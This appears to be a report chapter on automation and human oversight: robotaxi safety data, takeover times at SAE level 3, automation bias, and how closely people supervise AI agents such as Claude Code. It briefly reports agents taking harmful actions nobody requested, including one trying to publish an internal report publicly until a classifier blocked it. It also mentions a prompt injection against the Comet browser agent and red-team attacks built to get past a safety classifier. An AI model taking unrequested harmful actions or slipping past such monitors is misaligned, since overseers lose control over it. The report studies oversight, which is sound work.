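Waymo responded to a shortage of agents by reducing the number of requests its cars send them. It said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This is reasonable if the agents had nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but if they had often corrected it, the change would cause collisions while reducing delays.

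Decisions that were sensible individually caused trouble in combination, as with the relays in the 2003 blackout. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any robotaxi operator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

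This benchmark estimate starts from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Researchers then weight it towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. They also raise the number of injury crashes, since an estimated 32% are not reported to police. They count all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

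| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The published rates imply that Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 predicted by the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, meaning the range compatible with the data after allowing for chance, is about 79% to 85%. For serious crashes, Waymo had about 3 compared with a predicted 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. Both intervals assume that crashes are independent and cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not error in the benchmark.

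The advantage varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
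| After an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Junctions account for the largest share of the reduction in injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis at 56.7 million miles, found the same 96% reduction there, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. The counts don't show which vehicle was in front, but software can do little to stop another driver from hitting a car waiting at a light. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes* reviewed 45 serious crashes in data up to June 2025. The one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel rather than a driving error.

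Critics have reason to doubt the comparison, because Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result. Waymo answers that journals have reviewed the method and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This makes it unlikely that the figures are invented, but the benchmark may still be the wrong one.

The adjustment for unreported injuries may be inaccurate for some cities, because it comes from a national estimate. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison doesn't use this adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction, so Waymo's lower crash rate does not depend on it.

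The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would do better than average. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers overall. The comparison with recent models largely accounts for the age of the cars, but not for drunk driving.

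Robotaxis also often drive empty, with no occupants who could be injured in a crash. In California, Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Waymo answers that the data include injuries to anyone in a crash and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. The similar reductions in injuries and airbag deployments support this reply, although empty seats probably account for a small part of the difference in injuries.

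The comparison also covers only surface streets in places with little snow and does not adjust for the time of day, so it cannot show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on a freeway or on an icy road in Denver. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touches the robotaxi. Waymo excludes them because police data exclude human drivers in the same position. This makes the comparison fair, but if a driver swerved to avoid a robotaxi and hit a wall, the crash would not count against the robotaxi. Waymo points out that it counts collisions with its stopped cars, but the comparison still leaves out delays, such as the blocked ambulance in Austin.

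Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. There is strong evidence that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, but this does not necessarily hold for other operators. Insuring one of Pony AI's newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from 50% in 2025. This is some evidence of safety because insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, but premiums also reflect competition and negotiation, so they are weaker evidence than crash counts.

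### Extending a domain city by city

Operators usually enter a city in stages. In Waymo's move abroad, according to El Español, employees first drive the cars to map the streets, specialists then supervise the software during tests, and paying passengers come last. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. WeRide received a national testing licence in Spain in September 2026 and has begun mapping Madrid. In Zagreb, Pony AI began carrying invited passengers without a safety operator about five months after opening its service.

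The first public zone is generally small. Waymo opened in Nashville in April with about 60 square miles and in San Diego in September with about 50, according to UA.News. At the end of October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The additions included the Nashville zoo, La Jolla in San Diego and beach towns south of Los Angeles. Expansion next to an existing zone can be quick because the depots, staff and local experience are already in place. Pony AI similarly joined two separate zones in Guangzhou into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres after receiving a new licence in April.

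Operators say little about what it costs to enter a new city, but the number of cars gives some idea. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars for at least 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, and more than 500 for at least 900 around Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). That is about 1.4 and 0.6 cars per square kilometre. At those densities, 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) would need between 360 and 900 cars. At an illustrative $100,000 each, the cars alone would cost $36 million to $90 million. Waymo could spend less at first by spreading its existing cars more thinly, but passengers would wait longer and the cars would drive further empty to reach them.

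Those empty miles are a continuing cost, because if half of a car's miles carry no passenger, the fare for each paid mile has to cover the running costs of two miles. The operator must also pay for depots, charging, cleaning, remote agents and people who can collect a stranded car. WeRide limits its own spending abroad by supplying the software and remote support while local partners buy and run the fleet. Waymo has taken on $5 billion of debt to finance its expansion, and reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf.

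Waymo has nevertheless grown fast. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, a tenth of its current figure. But its total service area is roughly 5,000 square kilometres, or about 0.05% of the land area of the United States, based on adding Bloomberg's estimates for each city to the October expansion. Waymo started in these areas because they hold a far larger share of the country's taxi customers. A small town or a mountain road would need much of the same mapping and support for far fewer fares, so cost may keep robotaxis out of such places even where the software could handle the driving.

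## Why a person on standby often fails to step in

A carmaker can avoid running remote centres and recovery crews by selling cars whose owners take over when the software cannot continue. Level 3 of the oversight scale also relies on a person to step in. That person has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time, often after hours with nothing to do, and psychologists have known for decades that people do this badly.

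### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives the classic explanation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including most emergencies, to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over from it, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Norman Mackworth in which volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about a sixth of these jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Bainbridge concludes that it is "impossible" to watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. That is slightly too strong, since the volunteers still caught most of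 the jumps, but a quarter is a lot to miss if any miss could cause an accident. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because an operator needs time to understand what the system is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly step in can't prepare this way. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also takes more skill than normal. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice.

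A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how monitoring fails. Uber was testing a self-driving car with one employee in the driver's seat to watch the road. The sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly misclassified her and did not brake in time. The employee had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed the woman. Staff at Knight Capital failed at a later step, because they noticed the unexplained position early but did not understand it in time.

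### A ten-second warning

At SAE level 3, the driver doesn't have to monitor the road and may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car alerts them. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from UNECE, a United Nations body that sets vehicle standards, contains the main international rules for such systems. It originally limited them to 60 km/h. In June 2022, governments adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Each country still has to write the higher limit into its own law.

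If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins. It may begin at once after a severe fault. When the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example because the approved stretch of motorway is ending, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. At a speed v, with a deceleration a, the request must therefore come at least this far ahead:

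distance = 10v + v²/2a

The table uses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for such a stop.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 95 km/h, the top speed of the system Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany, the car travels 264 metres while it waits for the driver to take over. During that time the software has to keep driving safely in a situation it may have just detected is beyond its limits. If a car ahead brakes suddenly, the system must perform the emergency manoeuvre itself, because the regulation does not rely on a distracted driver to do it.

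The rules are also meant to make drivers easier to reach. According to UNECE, when the car issues a takeover request, it must immediately switch off any built-in display the driver is using for something else, but it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand. China's first approved cars issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat, unfastens the seat belt or closes their eyes for a long time, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*.

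### Who sells SAE level 3 cars

Few people have ever been able to buy such a car, and the German companies that sold them have been pulling back.

| Maker and country | Where the system may drive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes, Germany | Motorways, up to 95 km/h | On limited sale in April 2026; analysts expected Mercedes to drop it from updated models that year |
| Mercedes, United States | Freeways in California and Nevada, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Mercedes halted it by early 2026 |
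| BMW, Germany | Motorways, up to 60 km/h | On sale from 2024; BMW is ending it with the 2026 update of the 7 Series |
| Honda, Japan | Expressway traffic jams, up to about 50 km/h | Honda leased out 100 cars from 2021 and has announced a new system |
| BAIC (Arcfox), China | Set routes in Beijing, up to 80 km/h | Pilot fleet only |
| Changan, China | Congested roads in Chongqing, up to 50 km/h | Pilot fleet only |
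| Volkswagen, China | Public roads in Hefei | Test permit only |
| Ford, United States | Highways | Launch planned for 2028 |
| General Motors, United States | Highways | In testing; launch planned for 2028 |

Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state in the US. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make SAE level 3 profitable. S&P Global's analysts also report that Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its system in 2025 because of its cost, because it was complex to validate and because consumer interest was limited.

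The low speed limits explain much of the weak demand. The systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only up to 60 km/h, in good weather, on approved German motorways. For a commuter who pays €6,500, keeps the car for four years and drives to work 220 days a year, each hour of free time would cost about €22 if the system can drive for 20 minutes a day. If traffic and weather allow only five minutes a day, it would cost about €89. Development is also expensive. Industry respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey put the cost of an SAE level 3 highway system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of an SAE level 2 system that also works on city streets, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026).

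Liability is the other deterrent. S&P Global describes the manufacturer as liable from SAE level 3 upwards. Before launching Drive Pilot in the US, Mercedes announced that it would accept responsibility for crashes caused by a fault in the system while it was driving. The promise did not cover drivers who ignored a takeover request, and critics pointed out that makers are already liable for defective products. A Chinese official quoted in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) expects responsibility to be divided between the driver, the carmaker and the system's supplier. Responsibility is likely to be hardest to divide for crashes during a handover, because the car has asked the driver to take over and the driver may not yet have done so.

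China is slowly moving in the other direction. In December 2025 it approved its first two models, from Changan and BAIC, but consumers could then only book rides in such cars, not drive them. BAIC's pilot fleet had covered more than 150,000 kilometres by mid-October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026). Volkswagen also wants its technology to be ready by then, but its permit does not allow it to sell the cars, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

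Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot in the US with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers through city traffic and changes lanes but requires the driver to supervise. It opens to early users in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. This return to SAE level 2 solves the maker's liability problem, but the driver must again do the monitoring that level 3 had removed. That leaves the driver with the problem Bainbridge described, because the better such a system drives, the less there is to keep its driver alert.

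### What takeover experiments measure

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer reads or plays a game in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. An alarm then sounds, perhaps because two crashed cars are blocking the lane, and researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which reported 520 average takeover times. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. At 95 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in that time.

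Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, across studies, and in a statistical model that combined both comparisons. All three methods gave the same main results. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

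The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest times don't mean that people needed that long. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and simply used more of it. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern at shorter intervals:

| Time available | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
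| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Ten seconds therefore seems ample for an average driver, but some drivers take much longer than average to respond. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, younger drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data like these, about 5% would need more than 7 seconds and about 0.8% more than 10. For the older drivers in that experiment, who averaged 4.33 seconds, the shares would be about 8% and 1.2%. If roughly 1 in 100 responses took more than 10 seconds, a large fleet would have late responses every day, even though any single driver would rarely be late.

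Drivers can also start steering before they are in control of the car. Researchers generally measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, so a driver who quickly swerves into the next lane without looking would record a short time. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn that it measured the time of takeovers and not their quality, and that collisions are outliers that averages do not reveal.

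Almost all the 129 studies used simulators, which leave out most of what Bainbridge worried about. Nobody can get hurt, the session is usually short, and volunteers know that the researchers are likely to test them. An owner might get a takeover request after months without one, or while half asleep. Since people respond faster after their first takeover, experiments with repeated takeovers probably underestimate the delay on the road.

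Data from real cars have the opposite problem. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, but the people taking over were test drivers whose job was to watch the road. GM's current trials of 200 cars have the same limitation, since each car has a driver ready to take control. Jalopnik asks in *GM Is Testing Eyes-Free Driving In Michigan And California* (2026) how anyone can test eyes-off driving with a person whose job is to keep their eyes on the road.

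A longer warning helps only up to a point. Earlier reviews found that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. But according to Liang and colleagues, drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. They propose that cars predict how long the driver will need and add a safety margin. To do this, a car would have to detect correctly whether its driver was reading or asleep.

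### People who check a machine's recommendations

Requiring a person to approve each decision, as at level 2 of the oversight scale, does not necessarily avoid these problems. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to important events. The computer was reliable but not perfect. When it gave no alert for an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

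Experts do better, but by less than one might hope. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

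Both experiments took place outside normal work, and neither the students nor the radiologists could harm anyone. But the radiologists were doing a task from their own profession, and they had the image in front of them. In the cost comparison for reviews, c is the share of errors a reviewer catches. These results suggest estimating c from cases where the machine is wrong, because a reviewer's overall accuracy can look good just because the machine is usually right.

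### When approval becomes routine

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking volunteers to search images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reducing a system's error rate (p) can therefore also reduce the share of errors that its human reviewer catches (c).

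Hospitals have long dealt with warnings that people stop reading. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and they must respond before continuing. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many overrides were correct, because the software often warned about minor or already known risks. But correct dismissals can become a habit, and a doctor who has made 50 in a week is likely to dismiss the next warning quickly too. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands all day is in a similar position.

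One remedy is to have the system make fewer requests, as long as it keeps the consequential ones. Airports use another remedy. They occasionally add an image of a fake weapon to the scan of a real bag and tell the screener afterwards, which makes targets less rare and measures c directly. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The airport method largely avoids this problem because screeners learn immediately that the weapon was a test.

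### Where standby supervision works

Bainbridge still saw a role for people as a fallback, depending on how fast things can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person has time to work out the problem. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

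A well-designed SAE level 3 car follows most of this advice. It handles sudden hazards itself, gives the driver ten seconds to respond to slower ones, and stops if the driver does nothing. The slowest 1% of drivers then end up in a stationary car rather than a collision. Changan's approved model has backup braking, steering and power so that it can still slow down and stop after a critical failure. The best argument for SAE level 3 is that safety no longer depends on every driver responding. On fast roads, however, stopping in a live lane risks a collision from behind, and too few of these cars have been on the road to show how often that would happen.

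Extra time is not enough without a safe state to wait in. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the surprised crew pulled its nose up until the wings lost lift. They had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, but never understood what was happening. All 228 people aboard died. A robotaxi can pull over and wait for remote assistance, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

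### Why some developers skipped SAE level 3

After testing driver handovers on its own employees, Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, decided to build only cars that need no driver. Around 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on highways, on condition that they pay attention. Cameras in the cars recorded people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping at 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, described the tests in 2017 and said that people who had stopped paying attention found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

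Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters in an article republished by TimesLIVE that an SAE level 3 system must detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving for at least six seconds, "probably much more". He thinks it makes more sense to offer level 4 under enough conditions to be useful. A car that can drive through the warning period and then always reach a safe stop doesn't need the driver as a fallback, so it is at level 4 within its domain. To get there, a level 3 system must also handle the stops it now leaves to the driver, such as crossing three lanes to reach the shoulder after a fault.

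Carmakers still disagree about whether to skip level 3. Ford said about a decade ago that it would, but now plans an SAE level 3 system in which drivers retake control when prompted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026, "We are not developing L3 autonomy" (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). He sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and those that don't, and says GM will build a system that can operate safely without continuous supervision.

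That description doesn't settle the level, because an SAE level 3 car also drives without continuous supervision. Earlier reports said that drivers of GM's system would still have to take over at highway exits. Anderson's label is right if the car can always park itself safely when the driver has fallen asleep before an exit. If the car needs the driver to wake up, it is SAE level 3.

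## How independently software agents work in practice

A carmaker decides how much its car will rely on the driver, but with many AI agents the customer decides. One office may require approval before every action, while another runs the same product overnight with nobody watching. The autonomy a product allows is therefore weak evidence of how people use it.

### What the products allow

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of products. It covers the 30 agents, out of 95 candidates, that met its criteria at the end of 2025. Each agent had to be able to take at least three actions with software tools by itself, change its environment rather than only converse, and work out the steps of a loosely described task. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work, and either the product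 or its developer had to be prominent.

Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, which mostly click and type on web pages. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents for tasks like updating customer records.

The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, including its autonomy on the user-role scale. They relied on public documents and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four made substantive comments.

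Chat applications mostly fall between L1 and L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents reach L4 or L5. Enterprise platforms are at L1 or L2 while an employee designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, starting on its own when an email arrives or a database changes. Individual products can fall outside these typical ranges. ChatGPT Agent, for example, spans L2 to L4 and asks for approval at a shop's checkout.

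| Category | User-role scale | Oversight scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | L1–L3 | Level 1 or 2 where the user directs or confirms each step; level 3 or 4 while the agent works through a longer task |
| Browser agents | L4–L5 | Level 2 for any steps that need approval, such as payments; level 3 or 4 for the rest |
| Enterprise agents during design | L1–L2 | Level 1 or 2 |
| Enterprise agents after deployment | L3–L5 | Level 2 for actions that need approval; usually level 4 when an event starts the agent in the background |

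Whether an agent runs at level 3 or level 4 depends on whether someone is present and able to step in, which the ratings alone don't show. Staufer and colleagues found that users of two browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, cannot easily steer a task once it has started. If a user can watch Comet work but has no practical way to intervene, the agent is effectively at level 4. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four others act by themselves and document no way to do so, and some enterprise platforms can only stop all of a company's agents at once.

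A high autonomy rating describes a product's design and is not evidence that the agent is reliable. Comet has the highest autonomy in the index, yet the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it and no outside testing. In 2025, security researchers showed that malicious text on a web page could make Comet carry out commands. Of the 30 products in the index, 25 disclose no internal safety results.

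The index also cannot show what a typical agent is like, because it included only agents at L2 or above and left out specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use.

Lassiter and Bent repeat a claim that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. This does not necessarily contradict the L5 ratings, because one scale they reproduce uses "full autonomy" only for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, while L5 describes only the user's role in the task at hand.

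### How much independence users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's own usage data, including data from its coding agent, Claude Code. The Claude Code data measures "turns", the periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

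Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. It also does not show whether anyone was watching, since a developer may follow a 45-minute turn closely or step away during a short one.

Approvals and interruptions are better evidence of the user's role. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which would be a move from level 2 to level 3.

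That is plausible for some users, but there is little evidence for it. An interruption shows that someone was present, but the 91% of turns without an interruption could have been supervised or unsupervised. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

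Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses involve a person only when the software detects that it needs one, as with a robotaxi that requests remote assistance.

The study's other data set consists of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67%) than in the simplest tasks (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

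Claude made these classifications from the context that accompanied each action. It could miss a reviewer later in the customer's process, or count a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about hospitals or law firms.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws instead on developers' answers, from a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 74% of teams depend mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The first figure suggests that most of these agents regularly return to a person. The second is weaker evidence of their level, because people may evaluate results days after the agent has acted on them.

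### A coding agent, step by step

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a new default for individual and team subscribers, in which an automated classifier checks the actions instead. A typical task now runs as follows:

1. The developer describes the task. For a larger one, the agent may first present a plan, which the developer approves or rejects. The plan is at level 2.
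2. The agent reads the relevant files and proposes an action, such as running a command. Permission rules that the developer or an administrator set earlier apply first.
3. The classifier checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own environment. If it finds no problem, the action goes ahead. This is level 3 if the developer is watching and able to interrupt, and level 4 if not.
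4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval, so its actions drop to level 2.
5. The agent submits the finished change. If a developer must review it before merging it into the shared program, the merge is at level 2.

The classifier is a form of gateway control, like the limits on a trading algorithm's orders. It stopped one agent inside Anthropic from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to a company drive had failed. A trading limit compares a number with a threshold, but the classifier has to predict what a command would do, and it is sometimes wrong.

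### What the approvals were worth

The change formally moved many users from level 2 to level 3 or 4, but much of the supervision had already gone. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take another action. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let the agent run any command or had much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

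*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent is more autonomous than its configuration suggests if a person's approvals are a formality. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting faulty proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The company then gave the same commands to its classifier:

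| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Under these conditions, requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone, because the testers missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

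In the earlier cost comparison, c is the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause $5,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of these prevents about 7 cents of damage per command on average, but five seconds of the reviewer's time costs 10 cents. A classifier that catches 89% prevents about 45 cents. In this example, the human review costs more than it saves, even before counting the interruptions to the developer's work.

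One reason to discount the result is that the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Another is that Anthropic designed the study and benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. The experiment also didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. At Gusto, which uses the classifier, about 10% of sessions included a block.

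Data from real work support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, so the tasks may have differed. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

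People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for the direction of its work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may have reflected preferences rather than errors, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users caught mistakes.

### A customer-service agent, step by step

Enterprise platforms give businesses much of the control over the autonomy level of the agents they build. HubSpot Breeze, one of the products in the index, lets employees create agents by filling in templates. Agents need approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

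Suppose a furniture shop builds an agent on a similar platform to answer emails about deliveries:

1. An employee chooses what starts the agent, which records it may read and which actions need approval. A person makes all these decisions.
2. A customer's email arrives and starts the agent. Nobody at the shop has to open the message.
3. The agent finds the order, checks its delivery status and drafts a reply, at level 4 if nobody is watching.
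4. If the shop requires approval, an employee reads the draft and sends it, at level 2. Otherwise the agent sends it, at level 4.
5. The agent updates the customer's record. The shop might let it refund a delivery charge at level 4 but send any larger refund to an employee, at level 2.
6. If the agent cannot answer, it passes the conversation to an employee. A manager reads a sample of the other conversations the following week.

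The manager's check could reveal that the agent has been promising impossible delivery dates, but only after customers have taken a day off work to wait, so those replies remain at level 4.

An agent like Breeze can update customer records and send emails to customers, and these actions carry different risks. Staufer and colleagues note that Breeze works mainly on a company's own databases and tools, which limits its effect on the outside world. An employee can usually correct a wrong entry in a customer record, but Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. A shop could therefore sensibly leave record updates at level 4 and keep some replies at level 2.

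Customers can also act as a safeguard by objecting to a strange answer or asking for a person. This is easier if they know they are dealing with software, but enterprise platforms generally leave it to the business to tell them.

### Surveys of financial firms

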